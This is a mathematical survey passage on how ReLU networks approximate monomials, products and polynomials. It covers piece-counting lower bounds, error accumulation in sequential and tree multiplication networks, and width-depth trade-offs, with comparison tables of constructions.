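Over a short interval, a smooth function f is close to a parabola, and the three-point argument shows that the best line has an error of about |f″|h²/16. Keeping this below ε limits the length of the piece to 4√(ε/|f″|). Near a point x, the approximation thus needs √|f″(x)|/(4√ε) pieces per unit of length, and in total about

(1/(4√ε)) ∫ √|f″(x)| dx

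pieces. The estimate becomes exact, in ratio, as ε tends to 0.

For xᵏ on [0,1], the second derivative is k(k − 1)xᵏ⁻², and the integral of its square root is 2√(1 − 1/k). The number of pieces is therefore about

√(1 − 1/k) / (2√ε).

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the number of linear pieces needed is 354 for x², 408 for x³ and 474 for x¹⁰, and it never exceeds 500. For large k, xᵏ is close to e^(−k(1−x)), so raising the degree only squeezes the same curve towards x = 1, which shortens the pieces without adding more.

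A single hidden layer with about 1/(2√ε) units can thus approximate xᵏ for every k. The depth needed to approximate a monomial in one variable therefore doesn't have to grow with its degree, unless the error shrinks or the width is too small. Safran and Shamir explain why high powers behave differently from x². As k grows, xᵏ is almost flat on [0, 1/2], while its second derivative is at least k(k − 1)/4 on the short interval from 1 − 1/k to 1. Stretching that interval to length 1 divides the second derivative by k², so the lower bound falls below 1/4. High powers even become easy to approximate in mean squared error, since the constant 0 has an error of only 1/(2k + 1).

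Other polynomials of degree k do need more pieces. The Chebyshev polynomial T_k satisfies T_k(cos θ) = cos kθ, so for example T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. On [−1,1] it takes the values 1 and −1 alternately at the k + 1 points cos(jπ/k), for j = 0, …, k. A network whose uniform error is below 1 must be positive and negative at these points in turn. It therefore has to fall and rise alternately k times, and each fall or rise needs a piece of its own. So (W + 1)^L ≥ k, and

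L ≥ log k / log(W + 1).

With width 10 and degree one million, this requires six hidden layers.

For smaller errors, the integral of √|T_k″| is about 2.4k when k is large, so a piecewise linear approximation of T_k needs about 0.6k/√ε pieces. The depth is then at least (log k + ½ log(1/ε)) / log(W + 1), apart from a constant. This bound adds a term for the degree to a term for the accuracy, whereas a network that multiplies k factors one after another has a depth of about k log(1/ε), in which the two are multiplied.

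Growth with log k is the right order for the number of multiplications. Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T_m(T_n(x)) = T_mn(x), so for k = 2ʲ we can compute T_k by applying 2x² − 1 j times. But T_k has leading coefficient 2^(k−1), so approximating it is very different from approximating a single monomial.

### Constant depth at moderate accuracy

Counting pieces does not settle whether a network for the product x₁x₂⋯x_k of k different variables needs more depth as k grows. If all the variables are equal, the product reduces to xᵏ, for which the count hardly depends on k. Results on Boolean circuits show that the network does not need more depth, as long as the required accuracy is moderate.

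A threshold circuit is a network made only of threshold units, with binary inputs. Reif and Tate (1992), in *On Threshold Circuits and Polynomial Computation*, related these circuits to circuits whose gates add or multiply many integers modulo a prime. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can therefore multiply many integers. The standard method replaces each integer with its remainders modulo many small primes. Modulo a prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so the circuit can multiply remainders by adding exponents. Threshold units can add many numbers in two layers, and the Chinese remainder theorem then recovers the product from its remainders.

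Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) build a ReLU network around such a circuit in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*. The first layers convert each input to a few binary digits, the middle layers simulate the circuit, and the output layer converts the digits back into a number. For k inputs in [0,1], rounding each one to c digits changes the product by at most k·2⁻ᶜ, so about log₂(k/ε) digits are enough for an error of ε. If ε is no smaller than a fixed power of 1/k, the network has constant depth and a size polynomial in k.

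The result bounds only the average squared error, for the same reason that Safran and Shamir's digit extraction does. It also requires that the distribution of the inputs not concentrate too heavily near the points where a digit changes, which Vardi and colleagues ensure by limiting the density of each input.

This does not conflict with the lower bounds for x². With depth L fixed and width W polynomial in k, the lower bound on the error, 1/(8(W + 1)^(2L)), is only a power of 1/k, so counting pieces does not rule out errors of this size. But an error of ε = 2⁻ᵏ requires depth at least (k − 3)/(2 log₂(W + 1)), which grows almost in proportion to k if the width is polynomial. The digits are separate inputs to a threshold circuit, but a ReLU network has to extract them from a real number, and each further digit doubles the number of pieces.

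The 2016 and 2017 bounds keep the function fixed and let the error shrink. In a different line of work, the number of variables d grows, the width may grow only polynomially in d, and the error must be 1/d, 1/d² or another fixed power of 1/d. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explains why lower bounds on depth are so hard to prove there. At the time, the only known separation between two constant depths was between one and two hidden layers. Suppose some function needs more than k layers, counting the output layer, with k ≥ 4, but a larger constant number k′ is enough. Vardi and Shamir prove, under mild conditions on the function and the inputs, that some function would then need threshold circuits deeper than k − 2, while depth 3k′ + 1 would suffice. Proving such a separation for threshold circuits was a longstanding open problem.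 For k ≥ 6, a proof by the usual methods would also contradict the widely held belief that pseudorandom functions exist.

Vardi and colleagues extended the barrier to lower bounds against a single constant depth. It applies to functions whose slope is at most polynomial in d and which a computer can evaluate in exponential time, such as the product of d variables on [0,1]ᵈ. It does not apply to Telgarsky's sawtooth, or to T_k when k is exponential in d, because their slopes are exponential. It was therefore possible to prove that constant depth is insufficient for them. When k is polynomial in d, a network of constant depth and polynomial width can satisfy (W + 1)^L ≥ k, so the Chebyshev bound does not rule it out.

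The size of the weights matters little in either setting. The piece count holds for weights of any size. Vardi and Shamir show that when the width is polynomial in d and the error is a power of 1/d, huge weights reduce the required depth by at most a constant factor. If a network with k layers and arbitrary weights can approximate a function whose values are at most polynomial in d, a network with 3k + 3 layers and polynomially bounded weights can too. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) concerns an exponential depth hierarchy for ReLU networks in the mean-square sense.

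## From two factors to degree k: products in sequence, products in a tree, and sums, 2017 to 2020

Approximating a monomial of degree k takes several multiplication networks, and the output of one, including its error, becomes an input of the next. The total error is small and easy to control, so constructions differ mainly in how many multiplications must be done in sequence.

### How the errors add up

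Let P be a multiplication network with error at most δ, and let x₁, …, x_k be numbers between −1 and 1. The sequential product starts from p₁ = x₁ and computes

pⱼ₊₁ = P(xⱼ₊₁, pⱼ), for j = 1, …, k − 1.

Let eⱼ be the largest possible error of pⱼ. The error of the next step splits into two parts:

pⱼ₊₁ − x₁⋯xⱼ₊₁ = [P(xⱼ₊₁, pⱼ) − xⱼ₊₁pⱼ] + xⱼ₊₁[pⱼ − x₁⋯xⱼ].

The first bracket is the new error that P makes on its actual inputs, at most δ. The second is the old error, and multiplying it by xⱼ₊₁ cannot increase it. So eⱼ₊₁ ≤ δ + eⱼ. Since p₁ is exact, it follows that

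e_k ≤ (k − 1)δ.

Yarotsky used this argument to approximate products in Taylor polynomials, and Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, proved a similar bound by induction. An earlier error bound by Safran and Shamir is much larger because it covers any sequence of additions and multiplications of inexact numbers. For values in [−M, M], their bound allows the error to grow by a factor of up to 3M at every operation. With ten factors and M = 1, the nine multiplications could increase an error of δ to 3⁸δ = 6,561δ. The error of the sequential product is at most 9δ because one of the two factors in each multiplication is an exact input.

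Each extra fold in a multiplication network divides δ by four, so offsetting the factor k − 1 takes only about ½ log₂(k − 1) extra folds per multiplication, or five for a product of 1,000 numbers.

### Keeping the intermediate values in range

The bound δ holds only if both inputs of P lie in the interval that P was built for. The exact products all lie in [−1,1], but pⱼ can lie outside it by up to (j − 1)δ. Adding folds does not reduce the error there. For example, 1.1² = 1.21, but at x = 1.1 the three-unit squaring network returns 1.15 however many layers it has, because the first fold gives −0.2 and every later fold gives 0.

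The simplest solution is to build P for a slightly larger interval. If (k − 1)δ ≤ 0.1, every intermediate value lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. Building P for that interval multiplies its error by 1.1² = 1.21, which requires at most one more fold. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) does this for inputs in [0, 1], using the interval [−0.1, 1.1]. Yarotsky assumes only that δ < 1, so the interval must grow with the number of factors, and each multiplication needs about log₂ k more folds.

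Telgarsky instead clips the output h of each multiplication, replacing it with ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1). This leaves h unchanged between 0 and 1 and moves any other value to the nearer end of the interval. For inputs in [0,1], the true product also lies in [0,1], so clipping never increases the error. Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) also keeps the product in [0,1], using a multiplication network whose weights and biases are at most 1 in absolute value.

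A different formula for the product makes both measures unnecessary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²,

which gives the network

P(x, y) = fₛ(|x + y|/2) − fₛ(|x − y|/2).

For x and y in [−1,1], both values of fₛ lie in [0,1], so their difference lies in [−1,1]. This version also uses two squarings instead of three, so its width is 6 instead of 9. Both squarings overestimate by at most 4^(−s−1), and their errors partly cancel, so the error of the product is also at most 4^(−s−1). For x = 0.4, y = 0.2 and three folds, the output is 0.09375 − 0.0125 = 0.08125. The true value is 0.08, and the version with three squarings gave 0.075.

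DeVore and colleagues keep the three squarings and prove that for inputs in [0,1] the output stays in [0,1] anyway. Their network is

P(x, y) = 2fₛ((x + y)/2) − ½fₛ(x) − ½fₛ(y).

Since t² ≤ fₛ(t) ≤ t, the output is at most x + y − ½(x² + y²) = 1 − ½(1 − x)² − ½(1 − y)², which is at most 1. It is never negative because every sawtooth satisfies gⱼ((x + y)/2) ≤ gⱼ(x/2) + gⱼ(y/2), so each sawtooth contributes a nonnegative amount to the output.

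Their theorem bounds the error of a k-fold product by e·k·4⁻ˢ, provided that s ≥ 1 + log₂ k. The condition arises because they compare the outputs of P at the exact and the inexact partial product, so the bound depends on the slope of P, which can slightly exceed 1. The error split used above instead gives the bound (k − 1)4⁻ˢ for every s, because the intermediate values stay in [0,1].

### Products in a tree

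The sequential product has k − 1 stages, one for each multiplication. The tree product multiplies the factors in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. For k = 2ʳ this takes r = log₂ k rounds.

In a tree, both inputs of a multiplication can be inexact. If a′ and b′ approximate a and b, and all four lie in [−1,1], then

ab − a′b′ = a(b − b′) + b′(a − a′).

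The error after r rounds therefore satisfies eᵣ ≤ δ + 2eᵣ₋₁ with e₀ = 0, so eᵣ ≤ (2ʳ − 1)δ = (k − 1)δ. The sequential product has the same bound because both layouts contain k − 1 multiplications, each of which adds an error of at most δ, and later multiplications by numbers in [−1,1] cannot increase that error.

For a total error of ε, the textbook gives the tree a depth of order log k · log(k/ε) and a size of order k log(k/ε). If k is not a power of two, some factors pass through a round unchanged. *New error bounds for deep networks using sparse grids* (2017) multiplies d factors in the same way, allowing an error of ε/4 in the product of each half of the list. It gives both depth and size as of order |log₂ ε| log₂ d. The size can be of this order only if d is fixed, since the tree contains d − 1 multiplication networks.

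The tree is shallower than the sequential product but wider, because its first round uses k/2 multiplication networks side by side. The sequential product uses only one at a time, but it has to store the factors it has not yet used. One unit per stored factor is enough, since ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 for x in [−1,1] and a later layer can subtract the 1.

### Repeated squaring

If all the factors are the same number x, the multiplications in the first round of the tree all compute x², so one is enough. Each later round also needs only one multiplication. The tree then reduces to repeated squaring, and log₂ k squarings give xᵏ at constant width.

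This works directly only if k is a power of two. For other exponents, Telgarsky's network goes through the binary digits of k from left to right, starting with v = 1. For each digit it squares v, then multiplies v by x if the digit is 1. The exponent 10 is 1010 in binary, so v becomes x, x², x⁵ (x⁴ times x) and x¹⁰. After the first digit, this takes at most two multiplications per digit. The depth and the number of units are of order (ln(k/ε))². Li, Tang and Yu (2019), in *Better Approximations of High Dimensional Smooth Functions by Deep Neural Networks*, go through the digits from right to left for a network whose units square their inputs exactly.

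Repeated squaring uses far fewer multiplications, but its error bound is no better. If v approximates z and both lie in [0,1], then |v² − z²| = (v + z)|v − z| ≤ 2|v − z|, so each squaring can double the existing error. For x¹⁶, the errors of the four squarings are multiplied by at most 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the result, for a total of 15δ again. Multiplying by x adds δ without doubling the existing error, so the bound is (k − 1)δ for every exponent k. Telgarsky's proof uses the looser bound k²δ, which doubles the number of extra folds but does not change the order of growth.

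The table compares the layouts for k = 16, inputs in [−1,1] and an error below 0.001. Each multiplication network has two squarings with six folds each, so it has seven layers of at most six units, and its error is at most 4⁻⁷. The total error is then at most 15/4⁷ ≈ 0.0009 in every row.

| Layout | Stages | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential product of 16 variables | 15 | 105 | 20 |
| Tree product of 16 variables | 4 | 28 | 48 |
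| Sequential product for x¹⁶ | 15 | 105 | 7 |
| Repeated squaring for x¹⁶ | 4 | 28 | 6 |

Repeated squaring is better in every respect for a power of one variable, but a product of different variables requires a choice between smaller depth and smaller width. Many papers still use the sequential product, including *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) and *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026). Both also bound the weights, and the 2026 paper needs these bounds to measure the size of its class of networks.

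### Adding up the monomials

A polynomial of degree k in d variables has up to (d + k)!/(d! k!) monomials, which a network can compute side by side or one after another. Yarotsky computes them side by side in separate subnetworks, and the output layer adds up the results, weighted by their coefficients. The network is then as deep as a single monomial requires, but its width grows in proportion to the number of monomials.

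DeVore and colleagues compute the monomials one after another at a fixed width of d + 4. In every layer, d units carry the inputs x₁, …, x_d forward so that each new monomial can start from them. One more unit holds the running total, to which the network adds each finished monomial times its coefficient. The remaining three units do the multiplying. (The total can be negative, but a unit can still carry it if the network adds a large enough constant and subtracts it again at the end.) The three squarings of each multiplication also follow one another, so a monomial of degree k takes 3(k − 1)s layers with s folds per squaring. The depth of the whole network is

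3(k − 1)s × (number of monomials).

The table gives the resulting sizes for inputs in [0,1], an error of 0.001 and coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1. Their bound e·k·4⁻ˢ gives seven folds for degree 3 and eight for degree 10.

| Variables d | Degree k | Monomials | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 7 | 840 |
| 3 | 10 | 286 | 7 | 61,776 |
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 14 | 12,012 |
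| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 14 | 39,907,296 |

Computing the monomials one after another saves parameters, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only linearly with the depth. The saving largely disappears if only nonzero weights are counted, because the subnetworks in Yarotsky's layout are not connected to one another.

The depths in the table are larger than necessary because the network computes every monomial from the beginning. In one variable this can be avoided, since the sequential product for xᵏ also computes x², x³ and the other lower powers. Perekrestenko and colleagues used this in 2018 to approximate a polynomial a₀ + a₁x + … + a_k xᵏ in a single pass. Stage i takes in x, a running sum and an approximation y of xⁱ⁻¹, and it outputs x, the sum plus aᵢ₋₁y, and the product of x and y. In each layer, fifteen units multiply, two carry x and four update the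 sum, so the width is 21 for every degree. With the domain and the coefficients fixed, the depth is of order k log(k/ε). In Yarotsky's construction, the width grows in proportion to the degree. The method of DeVore and colleagues has a width of only 5 in one variable, but it computes each of the k + 1 monomials separately, so its depth grows as k² log(k/ε).

With several variables, no single chain of multiplications passes through every monomial, because each multiplication by a variable raises the degree by one and the chain meets only one monomial of each degree. The Horner scheme, which the textbook describes for one variable, still avoids the repetition. It writes the polynomial as

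c₀ + x(c₁ + x(c₂ + … + x·c_k)),

and works from the inside out, with one multiplication by x for each degree. For two variables x and y, we can write the polynomial as p₀(x) + y(p₁(x) + y(p₂(x) + …)) and apply the scheme to each pⱼ as well. Counting the multiplications shows that there are always fewer of them than monomials, whatever the number of variables. For ten variables and degree ten, this saves a factor of about nine compared with computing each monomial from the beginning. The width remains constant in k, with one extra stored value for each additional variable.

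The textbook also describes a binary tree that computes all the powers x, x², …, xᵏ together, with depth of order log k for fixed accuracy. For accuracy ε, it states a depth of order log(k/ε) and leaves the proof as an exercise. However, a tree of its multiplication networks has log₂ k rounds of about log(k/ε) layers each, which gives a depth of order log k · log(k/ε).

Telgarsky considers polynomials in which only q of the possible monomials occur. Computing a monomial factor by factor takes up to k multiplications. Raising each variable to its power by repeated squaring and then multiplying the d powers takes about d log k, which is fewer when the degree is high and there are few variables. The network built this way for each monomial has size of order d(ln(dqk/ε))².

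### Coefficients and the size of the domain

Since each monomial has an error of at most (k − 1)δ, the error bound for a polynomial is (k − 1)δ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This sum can be large even if the polynomial itself is small. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree ten is

T₁₀(x) = 512x¹⁰ − 1280x⁸ + 1120x⁶ − 400x⁴ + 50x² − 1.

The Chebyshev polynomial T_10 lies between −1 and 1 on [−1,1], but the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 3,363. Every multiplication needs six more folds to compensate. For T_k the sum is approximately ½(1 + √2)ᵏ, so each multiplication needs about 0.64k extra folds, and these alone give a network that multiplies in sequence a depth of order k². Writing the polynomial in another form can avoid this extra depth. For example, when k is a power of two, T_k can be computed by applying 2x² − 1 repeatedly.

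DeVore and colleagues note that a network can use less accurate, and therefore smaller, subnetworks for monomials with small coefficients. In the Horner scheme, the coefficients affect the range of inputs that the multiplication networks must accept, because the intermediate values can be as large as the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The size of the domain has a similar effect. To approximate x₁x₂⋯x_k for inputs in [−C, C], we can divide each input by C, use the network for [−1, 1] and multiply the output by Cᵏ. This also multiplies the error by Cᵏ, so each multiplication needs about (k/2) log₂ C more folds to keep the same accuracy. For a monomial of degree ten, that is 5 more folds if C = 2 and 17 if C = 10.

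Other ways of handling a large domain lead to the same factor. Perekrestenko and colleagues do not rescale the inputs. They build the multiplication network of each stage for a larger interval than the last, since the intermediate values grow from C to C², C³ and so on. If each multiplication has an absolute error of at most η, the final error is at most

η(1 + C + C² + … + Cᵏ⁻²).

This bound contains only Cᵏ⁻², but keeping the absolute error at η on larger intervals also takes more folds. Their depth for a polynomial of degree k therefore includes a term of order k² log C, because each of the k multiplications needs up to about k log C extra layers. *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds* (2023) obtains a similar bound, 4^(r−1)Mᵏ⁻²δ, for a tree product of k = 2ʳ numbers of size at most M, where δ is the error of a multiplication on [−M,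 M]. With a fixed number of folds, δ is proportional to M².

The growth looks less severe if we measure the error relative to the size of the result. A monomial of degree k reaches Cᵏ on [−C, C], so the error as a fraction of the largest value is the same as on [−1, 1]. *Deep ReLU networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for bandlimited functions* (2019) sets its accuracy this way, allowing an error of ABε₀ in the product of numbers from [−A, A] and [−B, B], where AB is the largest possible product.

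Replacing each variable x in a polynomial with Cz, where z lies in [−1, 1], multiplies the coefficient c of a monomial of degree j by Cʲ. The error bound for the whole polynomial therefore depends on the sum of |c|Cʲ over all its monomials. If C is less than 1, rescaling reduces the error. With the same network size, the error for a monomial of degree three is 1,000 times smaller on [−0.1, 0.1] than on [−1, 1]. This helps when a network approximates a smooth function by Taylor polynomials on small cells.

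## Trading width against depth for a given degree, 2020 to 2026

In the constructions so far, extra width only makes room for more subnetworks side by side. The squaring network still has three units per layer, so each layer makes one fold and divides the error by four. In *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, Lu, Shen, Yang and Zhang used extra width inside the squaring network as well. Their error bounds hold for every choice of width parameter N and depth parameter ℓ.

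### Several folds in one layer

The sawtooth gₘ has 2ᵐ linear pieces on [0,1], so one hidden layer of 2ᵐ units can compute it. The slopes of g₁, …, gₘ₋₁ change only where the slope of gₘ also changes, so weighted sums of the same units give the earlier sawtooths. One layer can therefore make m folds at once, with one more unit to carry the running total. The next layer takes gₘ as its input and makes the next m folds. After ℓ layers the network has made mℓ folds, and its error is at most 4^(−mℓ−1).

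A layer of 2ᵐ + 1 units thus divides the error by 4ᵐ, roughly the square of the layer's width, so the width appears in the base of the exponential.

Lemma 5.1 of Lu and colleagues gives a network of width 3N and depth ℓ whose error in approximating x² on [0,1] is at most N^(−ℓ). For the proof they choose the whole number m with

(m − 1)2^(m−1) + 1 ≤ N ≤ m2ᵐ

and let each layer make m folds. They give every sawtooth its own units, so a layer needs no more than m2ᵐ + 1 units, which is at most 3N. Since N ≤ m2ᵐ ≤ 4ᵐ, the error 4^(−mℓ−1) is at most N^(−ℓ).

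The last inequality is very loose. With N = 16, m is 3, so each layer divides the error by 64, but the lemma guarantees only a factor of 16. For large N, 4ᵐ is about N²/(log₂ N)², so the true exponent of N is close to −2ℓ.

The same idea works for any number p of pieces per layer. In the earlier two-layer network for x², the first layer leaves a remainder of Z(x)²/p², where Z is the zigzag with p pieces. The next layer can approximate Z(x)² in the same way as x², and its error is multiplied by 1/p². A network of width p + 1 and depth L thus has an error of at most 1/(4p^(2L)). The table shows what is needed for an error of 10⁻⁶. Its last two columns give the width that Lemma 5.1 requires and the smallest width that the piece count allows.

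| Depth | Pieces per layer p | Width | Parameters | Width by Lemma 5.1 | Least width by piece count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,501 | 3,000,000 | 353 |
| 2 | 23 | 24 | 673 | 3,000 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 208 | 300 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 136 | 48 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 106 | 15 | 1 |

Halving the depth at the same error roughly squares the width, so deep, narrow networks have the fewest parameters. Lemma 5.1 has −ℓ in the exponent instead of −2ℓ, so the width it gives is roughly the square of the width needed.

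*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* already grouped folds in 2017. It computes fₛ with a fixed number of layers, chosen in advance, and on the order of s·2^q nonzero weights, where q is the number of folds in a group. The constant in that bound depends on the depth, so the bound does not show how the error behaves when depth and width both change. Lu and colleagues' bound shows this and has explicit constants.

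A more recent result seems to contradict the error bound based on counting pieces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Approximation: A View from Polytope Decomposition*, approximate x² with error below 2^(−2N) using a single hidden layer of N + 1 units. An ordinary ReLU layer of that width produces at most N + 2 linear pieces, so its error is at least 1/(8(N + 2)²). For N = 9, this minimum is about 0.001, while the paper's upper bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

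The explanation is that each unit in their layers also receives the outputs of the units before it in the same layer. When its input is already available as a weighted sum, the tent map T(t) = 2t − 4 ReLU(t − 1/2) needs only one new unit, so every unit adds a fold. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that such links differ from added depth because they need no extra activations and add only one layer's worth of parameters. But the units have to be computed one after another, and for counting pieces they are equivalent to N + 1 layers of width one with skip connections. Their network for a polynomial of degree k has 2⌈log₂ k⌉ linked layers, or about (N + 2)⌈log₂ k⌉ ordinary layers, the same as for a tree of squaring networks with one fold per layer.

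### From squares to a product of two numbers

Like Yarotsky, Lu and colleagues obtain products from three squaring networks side by side. Each has width 3N and error at most N^(−ℓ) and enters the product with a factor of 2, so the product on [0,1] has width 9N and error at most 6N^(−ℓ). For inputs in an interval [a, b] they shift and rescale. If u = (x − a)/(b − a) and v = (y − a)/(b − a), then

xy = (b − a)²uv + a(x + y) − a².

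One more unit carries x + y past the squaring networks. (It carries x + y + 2|a|, which is never negative, and the output layer subtracts the constant.) The result is Lemma 4.2. For every N and ℓ and every interval [a, b], there is a ReLU network of width 9N + 1 and depth ℓ whose output differs from xy by at most

6(b − a)²N^(−ℓ).

Most later bounds that involve both N and ℓ build on this multiplication network. For N = 1 the lemma's error bound does not shrink as ℓ grows, so the lemma is vacuous. For N = 2 the bound halves with each added layer.

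### The degree in Proposition 4.1

For a monomial, Lu and colleagues multiply the factors one after another. Their Proposition 4.1 covers every monomial of degree at most k in d variables. For every N and ℓ there is a ReLU network with

- width 9(N + 1) + k − 1,
- depth 7k²ℓ,
- error at most 9k(N + 1)^(−7kℓ) on [0,1]ᵈ.

The proof writes the monomial as a product of k factors, repeating variables as needed and adding ones if there are fewer than k. Each of the k − 1 multiplications uses 7kℓ layers and accepts inputs from −0.1 to 1.1. By Lemma 4.2, the error of each is at most 6 × 1.2² × (N + 1)^(−7kℓ), which is below 9(N + 1)^(−7kℓ). These errors add up to at most 9(k − 1)(N + 1)^(−7kℓ). The term k − 1 in the width comes mostly from storing factors that the network has not yet used.

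The factor 7k in the depth of each multiplication keeps every intermediate value in range for any N and ℓ, because 9k·2^(−7k) is below 0.1 for every k. It also makes the error shrink quickly as k grows, which Lu and colleagues need to approximate smooth functions.

It is easy to misread this bound, because the error seems to improve with the degree. With N = ℓ = 1, it is about 0.001 for k = 2 and about 10⁻¹⁵ for k = 8. But the first network has 28 layers and the second has 448. If L is the total depth, then 7kℓ = L/k and the bound becomes

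9k(N + 1)^(−L/k).

At a fixed depth, the exponent in the error bound shrinks like 1/k as the degree k grows. With 448 layers and N = 1, the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁶ for degree 2 and 10⁻¹⁵ for degree 8.

Solving for the depth gives

L ≈ k ln(9k/ε) / ln(N + 1).

So the depth needed for a given error grows slightly faster than k, but more slowly than k². The proposition has a factor of k² because it makes the error fall exponentially in k. However, ℓ must be at least 1, so the proposition never gives a network with fewer than 7k² layers. For moderate accuracy, it is better to use Lemma 4.2 and choose the depth of each multiplication directly.

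### A tree with adjustable width

Lai, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, multiply the factors in a tree instead of one after another. They approximate analytic functions by polynomials whose degree k rises as the error falls, so how fast the depth grows with k is crucial.

Their Lemma 6 concerns xᵏ on [−1,1]. Write K = ⌈log₂ k⌉ for the number of rounds in the tree. For every N and ℓ and every whole number r between 2 and k, there is a ReLU network with

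- width 5r·2^K·N,
- depth 5K⌈K/log₂ r⌉ℓ,
- error at most 30N^(−5ℓ).

The proof feeds the tree with k copies of x and enough ones to make 2^K inputs. Each multiplication network is the one from Lemma 4.2 on [−1.1, 1.1], with rN in place of N and 5⌈K/log₂ r⌉ℓ layers. After all K rounds, the error is at most

30·4^(K−1)·(rN)^(−5⌈K/log₂ r⌉ℓ).

The number r is included to offset the growth of the error in the tree. The power of r contributes a factor of at most 2^(−5Kℓ), which more than cancels 4^(K−1). With a larger r, the network needs fewer layers per round but more units per layer. If k is a power of two, r = 2 gives width 10kN and depth 5(log₂ k)²ℓ, and r = k gives width 5k²N and depth 5ℓ log₂ k.

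Lai and colleagues present Lemma 6 as an improvement on Proposition 4.1 of Lu and colleagues, because its depth grows no faster than (log k)² rather than like k². But the error in Proposition 4.1 falls as (N + 1)^(−7kℓ), while the error in Lemma 6 does not improve with k. To match that error at about the same N, Lemma 6 needs a depth parameter of about 7kℓ/5. With r = 2, its depth is then about 7k(log₂ k)²ℓ, compared with 7k²ℓ for Proposition 4.1. The tree in Lemma 6 is therefore slightly deeper at degree 8, equally deep at degree 16, and about a tenth as deep at degree 1,024. It is also about k times as wide, unless k is large compared with N.

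The comparison also depends on how much of the proof goes into the statement. For k = 8, r = 2, N = 16 and ℓ = 1, the lemma promises an error of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the last line of its proof gives about 10⁻²⁰. If we drop r and choose the depth of each multiplication directly, the tree needs about

log₂ k · ln(8k²/ε) / ln N

layers. Compared with the sequential product at the same error, the tree therefore reduces a factor of about k to a factor of about log₂ k. Its width is k/2 multiplication networks instead of one.

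Most of that width is unnecessary for xᵏ because the tree computes the same products repeatedly. If k is a power of two, the tree reduces to repeated squaring. For other values of k, the row of x's followed by ones produces at most two distinct results other than 1 per round. Merging the copies reduces the width from 5r·2^K·N to at most 20rN. The full width is useful only for products of different variables, which the proof also covers.

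Lai and colleagues also use width to handle larger inputs. Multiplying k numbers between −C and C requires extra folds in every multiplication, which can come from wider layers instead of more layers. In their Lemma 7, C = D^H, where D and H are whole numbers and C is at least 7/2. The width is then proportional to D and the depth to H. The part of the error that grows with C cancels exactly, leaving an error bound of 96N^(−2k⌈log₂ k⌉H).

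A network can also trade width for depth when it approximates a whole polynomial in one variable. It first computes x, x², …, x^q with trees. It then multiplies all q results by x^q to get the next q powers, adds these to a running sum with their coefficients, and repeats until it reaches degree k. This takes ⌈log₂ q⌉ + ⌈k/q⌉ − 1 multiplications in sequence. For k = 64, this is 63 multiplications with q = 1, ten with q = 8 and six with q = 64. Lai and colleagues use this layout for the Legendre polynomials, a standard family in approximation theory. The width of their network grows like q³ because they build each of the first q powers with its own tree, although the later stages need only q multiplications in parallel.

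### Degree 8 with an error of one in a million

Approximating a product of eight variables in [0,1] to within ε = 10⁻⁶ takes seven multiplications. With N = 16, Lemma 4.2 gives a multiplication network of width 145 for inputs from −0.1 to 1.1, and its error with D layers is at most 8.64 × 16^(−D). The total error is then at most about 60 × 16^(−D). This is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ with six layers per multiplication, which is above ε, and 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ with seven.

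The sequential product therefore has 7 × 7 = 49 layers. Its width is 151, because the first multiplication uses 145 units and six more store the remaining factors. The tree has three rounds, for a total of 21 layers, and its first round needs four multiplication networks, or 580 units. The layer counts stay the same for inputs in [−1,1].

Approximating x⁸ by repeated squaring with the same multiplication network takes 21 layers of width 145. The squaring network of Lemma 5.1 needs only 18 layers of width 48, because its output always stays in [0,1] and six layers per squaring keep the total error at 7 × 16⁻⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷. If each layer instead uses its 48 units for a zigzag with 47 pieces and the running total, two layers per squaring are enough, so six layers of width 48 reach the same accuracy.

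The next table gives depth × width for networks that approximate the product of k different variables in [0,1] with an error of at most 10⁻⁶. The first two constructions have no width parameter. DeVore and colleagues run all squarings one after another. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* uses a tree with width 6k, depth (m + 5)⌈log₂ k⌉ and error k²·2^(−m), where m is a whole number that can be chosen freely.

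| Construction | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVore and colleagues, sequential | 273 × 11 | 2,646 × 67 | 49,104 × 1,027 |
| *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, tree | 93 × 48 | 222 × 384 | 450 × 6,144 |
| Lemma 4.2 with N = 16, sequential | 49 × 151 | 504 × 207 | 9,207 × 1,167 |
| Lemma 4.2 with N = 16, tree | 21 × 580 | 48 × 4,640 | 90 × 74,240 |
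| Lemma 6 as stated, r = 2, N = 32 | 45 × 2,560 | 180 × 20,480 | 500 × 327,680 |
| Lemma 6 as stated, r = k, N = 32 | 15 × 10,240 | 30 × 655,360 | 50 × 167,772,160 |
| Proposition 4.1 as stated, N = ℓ = 1 | 448 × 25 | 28,672 × 81 | 7,340,032 × 1,041 |

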